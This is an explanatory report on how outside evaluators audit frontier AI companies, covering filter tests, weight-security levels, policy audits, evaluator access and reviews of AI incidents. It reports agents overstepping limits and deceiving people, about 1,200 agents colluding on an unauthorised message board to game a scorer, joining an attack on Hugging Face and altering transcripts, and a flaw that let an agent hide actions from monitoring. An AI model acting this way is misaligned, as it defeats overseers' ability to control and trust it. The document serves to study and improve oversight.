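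Companies sometimes have good reasons to switch off filters. Wijk and colleagues themselves needed a version of the model without cyber classifiers to analyse the attack. An evaluator should therefore expect exemptions and ask what protection replaces the filter in each case. The evaluator also needs to know who can access the weights, how the company supervises the AI agents its staff use, and whether it follows its own rules when it releases a model.

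### Testing safeguards in production

The worked example about the public service used harmful test requests to check the filters. An evaluator of the whole company should also send those requests through staff tools and the systems that run tests. Every exemption from the filters should have a named owner, a reason and an expiry date, because people forget about temporary ones.

Companies often use several safeguards together, and multiplying their individual miss rates can make the combination look much better than it is. Suppose one filter checks requests, another checks answers, and each misses 5% of harmful conversations. If their misses are independent, only 0.25% will get past both. But if the second filter misses 80% of what gets past the first, the combined miss rate is 4%. Two filters trained on similar examples may well fail on the same conversations, so the evaluator should measure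 the combined rate directly.

The evaluator also has to check what happens after a monitor raises an alert. Suppose a monitor flags 0.5% of two million conversations a day, which is 10,000 alerts, and the company has 20 reviewers who can each read 100 a day. The reviewers will leave 80% of the alerts unread. A test of the monitor alone would miss this problem, but the evaluator could find it by planting marked test conversations and timing how long staff take to act on them.

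### Five security levels for model weights

Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without these safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from attacking outdated software to bribing staff. RAND defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a system can probably stop, and listed measures for each level after interviewing 32 experts.

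RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It doesn't specify what evidence a reviewer should ask for, so the last column below is inferred from the measures.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of RAND's measures | Evidence a reviewer could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Access controls and logs; multifactor login; fairly regular software updates | The list of people with access; login settings; update dates on a sample of machines |
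| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers; monitoring of copies; outside security reviews | An inventory of copies, checked against a search of the company's storage; outside reviewers' reports, with proof of repairs |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy; approval by several people; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of security | Approval records for a sample of accesses; a supervised attempt to copy weights from a staff account; the report of an expert attack team that had seen the design and code |
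| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing; four independent layers | Measurements of the output limit; attestation reports; results of repeated attempts to extract weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; formal verification of key hardware; eight independent layers | Inspection of the site and its cables; hardware proofs that a second team has checked; access records that match camera footage |

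Each security level includes the requirements of the levels below it. At SL1, a reviewer can mostly rely on settings and documents, but from SL3 upwards someone has to test the defences by trying to steal the model weights. The chips' own security becomes important at SL4, because RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware to protect the most critical points.

A reviewer can test the hardware limit in the SL4 row fairly precisely. RAND says the weights of frontier models take up terabytes. Copying out two terabytes would take about 33 minutes at a gigabyte a second, but 23 days at a megabyte a second, which would give the security team much longer to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

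Securing the main store of weights to a high level achieves little if a less protected copy exists elsewhere. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a company has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, the public service, and customers' own premises. A company that claims to have reached SL3 should state which of these settings the claim covers.

Experts also agree less about what a high rating means than a low one. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. At the top of the scale, some believed that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. A reviewer should therefore report the measures in place and the attacks that failed, as well as the level.

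In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first draft of the requirements in 2026, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5. The original levels cover only weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds five similar levels for research know-how, which is harder to guard because a person can pass some of it on in a short conversation.

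When RAND discussed insiders in 2024, it mostly meant employees. Reviewers should now count AI agents as insiders too, because OpenAI's own agents compromised parts of its research infrastructure in July 2026. The list of who has access to the weights should include every automated account and name the person responsible for each.

### Comparing written policy with actual decisions

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a company's practices with its own safety and security policies, as well as with regulations and industry best practice. To do this, an auditor first has to turn the policy into duties that leave records. For example, "The safety lead signs off after seeing the final test results, and before any customer gets access" should leave dates for the results, the sign-off and the first customer access, and the auditor can check that they are in the right order. A statement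 like "We test models thoroughly before release" leaves no such record. The auditor should use the version of the policy in force at the time of the events, since a later version may have dropped the duty.

The auditor needs a complete list of decisions, preferably from a source that the safety team doesn't maintain. For example, an auditor who samples releases from the servers' deployment logs can find ones that were never approved, which would be missing from a folder of signed approvals.

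A company makes few major release decisions in a year, so the auditor can examine them all, but it may make thousands of smaller changes, which the auditor has to sample. Suppose staff made 2,000 changes in a year, 100 of them in the weeks before a launch, and skipped approval only for 20 of those 100. A random sample of 60 from the whole year has a 46% chance of including a skipped approval, while a random sample of 15 from the launch weeks has a 97% chance. The auditor should therefore take extra samples from periods when people were in a hurry, and report them separately so that nobody mistakes the error rate in those samples for the company's average.

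Private interviews help the auditor learn where to look. The auditor should choose people from the full staff list, see them without managers or company lawyers, and ask about particular events before mentioning the policy. "What happened the last time a test result came in late?" is harder to answer with a rehearsed line than "Do you follow the release process?" If an engineer describes a shortcut, the auditor can look for it in the records without revealing who mentioned it. Interviews are less useful when the company picks the interviewees, as Mother Jones reports OpenAI will do for Apollo Research's assessment. People may also keep quiet because they fear losing their jobs or because a bad practice now seems normal to them.

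Questionnaires are cheaper, but the answers are unverified. In a safety survey by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers had received early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. An auditor with access to the records could check how many days before launch the testers received the final version.

Checking the underlying data can change how much confidence a conclusion deserves. In 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of people who used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's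 evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests. An audit report should state separately whether the conclusion is right and whether the company's evidence supports it, since a company that uses a poor method may reach a wrong conclusion next time.

Outsiders without access to records can make only limited comparisons of this kind. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, compared OpenAI's conduct with the commitments that attorneys general secured when the company restructured. It saw early signs that OpenAI's nonprofit was supervising the business less closely than the agreements intended, but acknowledged that much of the relevant information isn't public.

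### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is the broadest outside check of internal AI use so far. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March, and examines whether the agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information that METR couldn't get from the models alone, covering the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public information could be published, and then wrote a public report that didn't need the companies' approval.

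METR organised the evidence as a detective might, under means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives some details of each:

- For means, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' information about how they used agents. Agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks if progress was cheap to check, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.
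- For motive, it relied mainly on real incidents and on the incentives in training, and gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.
- For opportunity, it studied how the companies monitored their agents. Monitoring the agents' reasoning seemed likely to work, because the best models needed to reason in words to do hard tasks, and real monitors had caught many harmful actions. Outside tests have also found weaknesses in companies' internal monitoring.

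METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months as models improved.

Some of the evidence consisted of the companies' own claims. For instance, METR relied on the companies' statements that they hadn't deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible.

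METR also discloses that a company could leave the pilot without anyone outside knowing, at any time before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a company with worse results dropped out. Companies could also have information removed or made anonymous, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. To protect its working relationships, METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to its assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. The report helps readers judge how worried to be about the industry in early 2026, but it is much less useful to a customer or regulator who has to decide about one company.

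### The review of the Hugging Face incident

The August 2026 review covered a single incident at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working for METR under contract. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to attack a program through a specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be attacked that way, so many agents had an impossible task.

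The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could get it to pass them. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

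The agreement listed seven questions, on topics including the models involved, their instructions, their reasoning and their cooperation. It left out how well the safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone, and whether OpenAI's repairs were adequate. The review is therefore good evidence about the agents' behaviour, but it isn't an audit of OpenAI's security.

OpenAI first planned for two days on site, then invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all. By the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They could trace only three of the 15 messages related to the attack, and a more thorough search by OpenAI later found six. Most of the relevant agents were evidently missing from the transcripts,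 which is why the extra visits mattered.

OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300. When the investigators repeated the test, they judged that the agents in the new set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Auditors could use the same method wherever two sets of records should describe the same events. A sample from one set shows how complete the other is, so a company can't pass just by handing over a lot of documents.

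Complete records can still be wrong. The investigators found that the agents had made small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts, and couldn't rule out others that were harder to see.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents overlooked data, reported differences that didn't exist and sometimes described malicious behaviour too charitably. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Counts that the investigators traced back to the original messages deserve more confidence than their descriptions of what particular agents in the transcripts were thinking.

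OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the basic scope and terms of the work. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the places they mark. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again influenced some of their editing decisions. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, calls the result "not exactly a complete study". That is fair, and the investigators say much the same in their report. But in six days of work they produced a detailed outside account of an attack whose records OpenAI was still sorting through.

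### Whether incidents reveal what scheduled evaluations miss

The attack exposed two gaps in the schedule of outside evaluations. Evaluations tied to product releases would never have covered the internal research model. METR's company-wide assessment could have covered such a model, but its window closed in March, and METR tentatively plans the next one for late 2026.

Scale was another problem, because an evaluator who runs a hundred agents separately can learn whether each one cheats but not what a thousand would do together. Even after the incident, Greenblatt said researchers lacked "good approaches for understanding/overseeing the activity and aims of AI" when many agents cooperate.

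Scheduled evaluation had already found some related behaviour, however. METR had reported in May that agents overstep their limits to finish hard tasks, and in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often. Both findings fit the apparent motive for the attack. The incident added evidence of how many agents would cooperate and how much damage they could do to a real company.

Reviews after incidents examine only failures that somebody noticed, so a company with poor monitoring may have fewer incidents to review than one that looks carefully. A single incident also gives little idea of how common the behaviour is. The investigators at OpenAI did not examine whether the incident they reviewed was part of a wider pattern. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and search the training data, partly to find out how often similar behaviour occurred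 there.

Brundage and colleagues propose using both approaches, with regular in-depth assessments, extra reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and automated checks in between. How to divide the money between them depends on how many warning signs scheduled evaluators could have found. One could estimate this by taking a set of past incidents, listing the signs already in the company's records, and counting how many the previous evaluation had reported. In the Hugging Face case, several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. An evaluator who had sampled training transcripts in June, a month before the attack, might have found some of them.

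## Combining the findings into one conclusion

By the end of an audit, an evaluator of the public service might have matching hashes, attestation reports from the serving machines, a clean filter test and a sample of change records. The buyer wants to know whether the service runs the tested model with its safeguards on. It does only if all five sub-claims in the worked example are true.

Suppose the evaluator is 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. It could be as high as 95% if the errors always occur together, or as low as 75% if no two errors ever do. An evaluator who doesn't know how the errors are related therefore has to be 99% sure of each sub-claim to be at least 95% sure that all five are true.

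### How one result affects another

The filter test applies to users only if the routing rules send their requests through the same filters. The matching hashes help only if the servers load the file that the evaluator hashed, and attestation can provide evidence of that. Good change records let the evaluator apply both results to days when nobody was testing.

A finding can also weaken another result without contradicting it. If an engineer describes an emergency change in July that nobody logged, the hashes may still match in August, but they no longer show which weights the company used in July. If a group of customers bypasses the filters, the filter test is still correct for everyone else.

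Agreement between two records means little if both come from the same source. If the same engineers can edit both the deployment log and the change log, having both is hardly better than having one. A cloud provider's bill, however, is a separate check.

Anthropic argued that its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 had found no evidence of dangerous misaligned goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the first claim but was uncertain about the second, which makes the clean assessment less reassuring. METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence against frequent, obvious harm but weak evidence against rare or delayed harm.

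Findings can be sound even when the reasoning that connects them is wrong. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims, because this would require both an awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human expert. Tests indicated that the model didn't have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes that severe harm requires so much stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems without anyone hiding anything. The paper's other main example is weaker, because the coding error at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 caused losses of just over $460 million, well below the paper's $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike case is still a serious challenge to DeepMind's argument, and better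 stealth tests wouldn't resolve it.

### The effect of an untested share

Some combinations are simple enough to calculate. Suppose the evaluator sends 300 harmful requests, chosen at random from the agreed weapons test, and the filters block them all. As with the 300 matching re-runs in the worked example, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because none of their patients has had a complication.

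Now suppose that 5% of traffic runs on a configuration that nobody tested, such as a cloud partner's copy with its own filters. The evaluator knows nothing about the failure rate there, so in the worst case it is 100%. If *w* is the untested share and *p* is the upper bound for the tested part, the bound for the whole service is:

(1 − *w*) × *p* + *w* = 0.95 × 1% + 5% = 5.95%

| Next step | Worst-case failure rate for the whole service |
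|---|---|
| None | 5.95% |
| 2,700 more clean trials on the tested configuration | About 5.1% |
| Evidence that only 1% of traffic is untested | About 2.0% |
| 60 clean trials on the untested configuration | About 1.5% |

Running ten times as many trials on the tested configuration barely lowers the bound, and no number of them could bring it below 5%. Running 60 trials outside that configuration lowers it far more. The 1.5% figure allows for the chance that either of the two bounds is wrong.

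METR's review of Claude Opus 4.6 describes a gap of this kind. Anthropic had scanned its reinforcement learning environments, the exercises used to train the model, for incentives to seek power, but the scan failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic then did a basic human review to check that these environments didn't look more worrying than the rest, and METR said this substantially reduced its uncertainty. Scanning the other 96% again would probably have reduced it much less.

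### What breaks the calculation

The trials have to be random, representative and roughly independent. If the 300 requests are ten requests worded 30 ways each, they may provide little more evidence than ten trials, and the bound for the tested part rises from 1% to 26%.

The calculation also assumes that 5% of harmful requests go to the untested configuration, just as 5% of all traffic does. An attacker who discovers that the partner's copy has no filters will send every request there. For a claim about determined attackers, the evaluator should therefore report the result for the weakest route as well as the average.

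The 5% is uncertain too. If it comes from the company's logs, the bound depends on those logs. If the evaluator estimates it from 300 matching re-runs, the upper limit is about 1%, or about 2% if a re-run detects only half of the substitutions.

Assuming that the untested part always fails may be too pessimistic, since a cloud partner probably has some filters. The evaluator can assume a lower failure rate, but should state it so that readers can substitute their own.

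A more serious problem arises if a model behaves differently under test, because then none of its ordinary use has been tested. Suppose all 300 trials were clean, but the model's recorded reasoning showed no suspicion of a test in only 60 of them. Those 60 trials support an upper bound of about 5% on its failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test, and only if it had no unrecorded suspicions. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that if a model uses a single strategy for everything it recognises as a test, those tests can reveal only a limited amount, however many are run.

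Clean results are also less informative about rare harms. Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, considers 520 prompts without a failure. If an evaluator initially thinks failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, this result lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability falls only to about 44%.

### Where to spend the next hour

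An evaluator can use the formula to estimate where more work would help most. In the example, the untested share adds 5 percentage points to the bound, and the limited number of trials adds less than one. The evaluator should therefore find out what runs on the untested 5%, or get access to test it, before running more trials. If the untested share were 0.1%, more trials would help more.

The type of test matters as well as the number of tests. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a skilled attack campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would then be as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure would be for a failure rate of 0.05% rather than 0.1%. A campaign that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

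Many doubts can't be expressed as a failure rate, such as whether a supplier altered the firmware or whether staff told the truth. Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found it hard to express confidence in a safety case as a number, although trying to do so can improve the case. They propose a method for deciding which doubts to investigate first. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case found that scoring the evidence formally made them examine it from different angles, but the scores themselves weren't directly useful. It is therefore better to give numbers for the findings that come from samples and describe the other doubts in words than to invent one percentage for the whole audit.

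### Writing the conclusion

After an audit like the one in the example, a company might want to announce that "independent auditors confirmed that our service runs the tested model with its safeguards on". The evidence supports something more like this:

> Between 1 June and 31 August, we sent 300 randomly chosen requests from an agreed weapons test to the chat website and developer interface. The filters blocked all of them. We are 95% confident that the filters missed no more than 1% of such requests on these routes. A statistical comparison found no difference between the model on these routes and the one tested in May. Company logs show that these routes carried 95% of traffic. A cloud partner serves the other 5%, which we could not examine because the partner did not give us access. In the worst case, the filters missed about 6% of such requests across the whole service. We give this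 conclusion at AAL-2, which assumes that the company is not deliberately deceiving us. We took on trust that the logs were complete and the chips genuine. The two passages the company removed from the public version of this report do not affect our conclusion. The conclusion no longer applies if the weights, serving software, chip types or safeguards change.

Brundage and colleagues want reports to explain why an auditor left anything out, such as a lack of resources or the company denying access. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to draw adverse inferences, as standards for financial auditors allow. Assuming the worst about the untested 5% is a simple way to do this, and it gives the company a reason to open that part to inspection.

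METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a good example of a limited conclusion. METR lists the assurances it relied on, such as that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically, and says it assumed they were true without verifying them. It also names risks it didn't assess, including misalignment and misuse by people.

METR concluded that another six months of development posed little risk of automating AI research or of models surviving independently of humans, unless progress broke from its trend. Its worst-case projection was a 50% time horizon of 13.4 hours by April 2026. METR's very uncertain June estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol is consistent with that projection.

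A report should also show which parts of a conclusion are weak. When METR reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6, it rated most claims on three questions: whether Anthropic had explained the evidence clearly, whether its reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with the claim.

In the same review, METR assessed Anthropic's redactions by their scope, their justification, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected METR's disagreements with the report. The last matters most to readers who rely on the conclusion. An evaluation report should also disclose any right the company had to block findings, even if the company changed nothing. METR (2026) disclosed this in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

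### When the conclusion lapses

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case recommend that a safety case state how long it remains valid and why, and what model behaviour would make it invalid. This matters because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the case says the model lacks.

A change to one layer rarely invalidates everything, so the report can specify which checks to repeat.

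| Change | Findings in doubt | Findings that probably still hold | First check to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint | Capability and alignment results; tests of filters that read the model's answers | Chip and firmware checks | Safety tests on the new weights |
| Compiler change | The match between tested and served answers | The hash of the weights | Saved prompts, compared before and after the change |
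| New chip type | Attestation of the serving machines; the match between answers | Policies and approval records | Attestation of the new machines, and test requests sent to them |
| Altered filter, threshold or exemption | The filters' failure rate | Tests of the model without filters | The agreed harmful requests, on every affected route |

A conclusion can stop being valid because of events outside the company. Anthropic listed conditions under which its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 would also apply to other models in the near future. METR wanted to add the condition that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, because such a developer might have weaker safeguards against sabotage. Monitoring Anthropic's servers would not show whether this condition still held.

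The conclusion should also identify the documents it covers. METR (2026) named the versions of Anthropic's report it reviewed, dated 11 February and 3 March, and promised to update its review if later changes materially affected its opinions.

### What continuous monitoring adds

An evaluation report can be out of date by the time it is published. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's August 2026 report covers events only up to 15 July, a gap that would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. A system can also change just after an evaluation ends. Anthropic's routing fault began on 5 August 2025, so an accurate report on its routing dated 4 August would have been wrong the next day.

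Monitoring shortens the time people rely on an outdated conclusion. If an evaluator returns every 90 days, a change at a random time goes unnoticed for 45 days on average. A small daily test can often catch it sooner. Ten requests a day from separate accounts would have had an 85% chance of including at least one misrouted request before the share of misrouted traffic jumped on 29 August. The monitor would still have had to detect the difference in the answer.

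Frequent tests also produce frequent false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 a year, and staff might start to ignore the alerts. The evaluator can set a stricter threshold for daily alerts and check each one with a larger test.

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which a certificate lists the conditions it depends on, and the auditor flags or downgrades it when one of them changes materially. Companies would warn auditors of planned changes. Aviation and information security have comparable rules, but AI systems change more often, and there is no agreement on how large a change in capability should trigger a new review. A signed list of hashes for the weights, software and filter settings would provide an automatic trigger. A new list could suspend the certificate until the evaluator has repeated the relevant checks, which might take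 only a few minutes for a small software update.

However, monitoring only helps with what it covers. A monitor that watches 95% of traffic for a year still leaves a worst-case failure rate of at least 5%. A dishonest company that supplies the monitoring data could also keep the certificate valid by sending the same reassuring records every day.

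## What access evaluators need and what developers protect

In the previous section's example, a cloud partner refused access to 5% of a service, and the worst-case estimate of the failure rate rose from 1% to about 6%. Evaluators have to negotiate for almost everything beyond an ordinary user account. Their access determines which claims they can check, and other people can check only the reasoning that evaluators are allowed to publish.

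### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probabilities of candidate tokens. With white-box access, the evaluator can use the weights, see everything the model calculates, and retrain it. They also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about the model such as its training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

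| Access | What the evaluator can do | A claim it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Ask questions, try attacks by trial and error, compare answers over time | "The public service refuses these requests" |
| Grey-box | See how close the model came to a different answer | "The model refuses these requests by a wide margin" |
| White-box | Calculate attacks from the weights, retrain the model, examine or change its internal activity | "A thief who retrained the model could not get this ability out of it" |
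| Outside-the-box | Trace behaviour to its cause in training, and find out what the company already knew | "Training did not reward this behaviour" |

Suppose a model misbehaves only when a request contains one particular sequence of three tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible sequences, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. An evaluator with the weights can calculate gradients, which show how the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly, and use them to direct the search, though the evaluator may still miss the trigger.

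Black-box tests are still the right choice for some claims. They put the evaluator in the position of an ordinary user, and anyone with an account can repeat them. An evaluator with white-box access to a copy of the weights can't tell from that copy whether the public service has its filters on. Deeper access doesn't guarantee better results, although only the teams with deep access found the hidden objective in the auditing game described earlier.

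Later proposals, such as those by Brundage and colleagues and by Charnock and colleagues, focus more on access to the company. In October 2026 METR proposed that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), that would include training code and the company's simulation tools. Without internal records, an evaluator could not have worked out how 1,200 agents came to share a message board, even with the weights of every model.

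### What developers are afraid of losing

Theft of the model weights would be the most serious loss, but weights are also among the easier things to protect during an evaluation. The files are so large that the output limits described earlier would make copying them very slow.

A trade secret, such as a better way to train a model, may fit in one sentence, and an evaluator who has understood it will still know it after leaving. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that AI companies worry about embedded staff taking proprietary information to rivals, as reported in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

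Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR's embedded team also can't discuss its work with METR colleagues who are helping Anthropic on other projects. This reduces the risk of a leak, but it also prevents the people best placed to spot a mistake in the team's reasoning from seeing the evidence.

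Customer data is easier to handle because an evaluator rarely needs to know who wrote a message. The company can run the evaluator's search on its own machines and release only the counts. The evaluator then has to trust that the search ran as written, or check it on planted records with known answers.

Developers also worry about misuse. To test dangerous abilities properly, an evaluator needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and a careless evaluator could let someone else use that version. A detailed report on how the model helped with a weapon could also help an attacker.

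These are all good reasons for some limits, but a company could also cite them to hide an embarrassing result. A source with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what laboratories consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, a large gain in training efficiency would be valuable to a rival and important evidence of how fast dangerous abilities might arrive.

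### Why evaluators keep their tests secret

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If the questions get out, a developer can train on them, either deliberately or by collecting them with other text from the web, and the score is then a poor measure of how the model handles new questions. Some questions, such as those about making a pathogen, are dangerous in themselves, and a government may classify them.

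Black-box testing exposes these questions to the developer, because every prompt passes through its servers. An evaluator can ask the company not to keep logs, but usually can't confirm that it complied. With an ordinary connection, the safest course is to use each prompt only once, which is expensive when experts have to write replacements.

Trusted execution environments can protect both the evaluator and the developer, as in AVERI's August 2026 pilot with Google. They work well for a fixed test that produces a score, but less well for an investigation, where each answer raises a new question and the investigator wants to explore.

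A secure room lets the evaluator explore the model more freely. The evaluator brings the test on an encrypted drive, runs it on a machine with no outside connection, and erases it under supervision. Both parties inspect what leaves the room. The evaluator still has to trust the machine, unless someone other than the developer supplied it. A less demanding option is an interface that returns the model's internal activity or gradients but not its weights. The developer must limit its use, because enough detailed outputs may let someone reconstruct parts of the model.

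Evaluators can also prove that they didn't change a secret test after seeing the results. Before the work starts, they publish a hash of the questions and scoring rules. Later, they show the questions and rules to an arbitrator, who recalculates the hash to check that it matches. This takes almost no effort and would help settle arguments over whether an evaluator had picked the questions that made the company look worst.

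None of these methods protects a trade secret that the evaluator must understand to judge a risk. For such secrets, companies rely on contracts and control over publication. METR outlined its own precautions in *How We Protect Confidential Information*, published in February 2026.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes this as the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second have more access and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. Those in the third have employee-like access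 and similar publication rights.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic may give it more access and freedom afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and has begun talks with others, including Hugging Face.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic set out for evaluating frontier models: expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restriction. First-tier evaluators don't meet the fourth condition, because Anthropic can stop them from publishing. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company.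 That may be reasonable for a pilot, but readers of a first-tier report should keep in mind that Anthropic could have blocked it.

### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI had already tried an embedded arrangement from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

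The next table compares that pilot with Anthropic's agreement with METR and OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Two people over three weeks |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about models subverting their developer's intentions | The system that monitors internal agents |
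| Access | Internal tools, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; OpenAI can withhold items for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Internal code and documents, on OpenAI's devices and with an escort |
| Staff contact | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else | Some technical staff |
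| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | Broad public summary |
| Redaction | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Sensitive information |
| Disclosure of redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions | The evaluators could not disclose them independently |

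The last row matters because readers can't tell a heavily cut report from a complete one if the evaluator can't say that something is missing. METR and Redwood expected more openness in future evaluations, and Apollo's terms provide it.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Accounts by Mother Jones and Mowshowitz show that the access differs widely.

| Assessor | Main access | Main limit |
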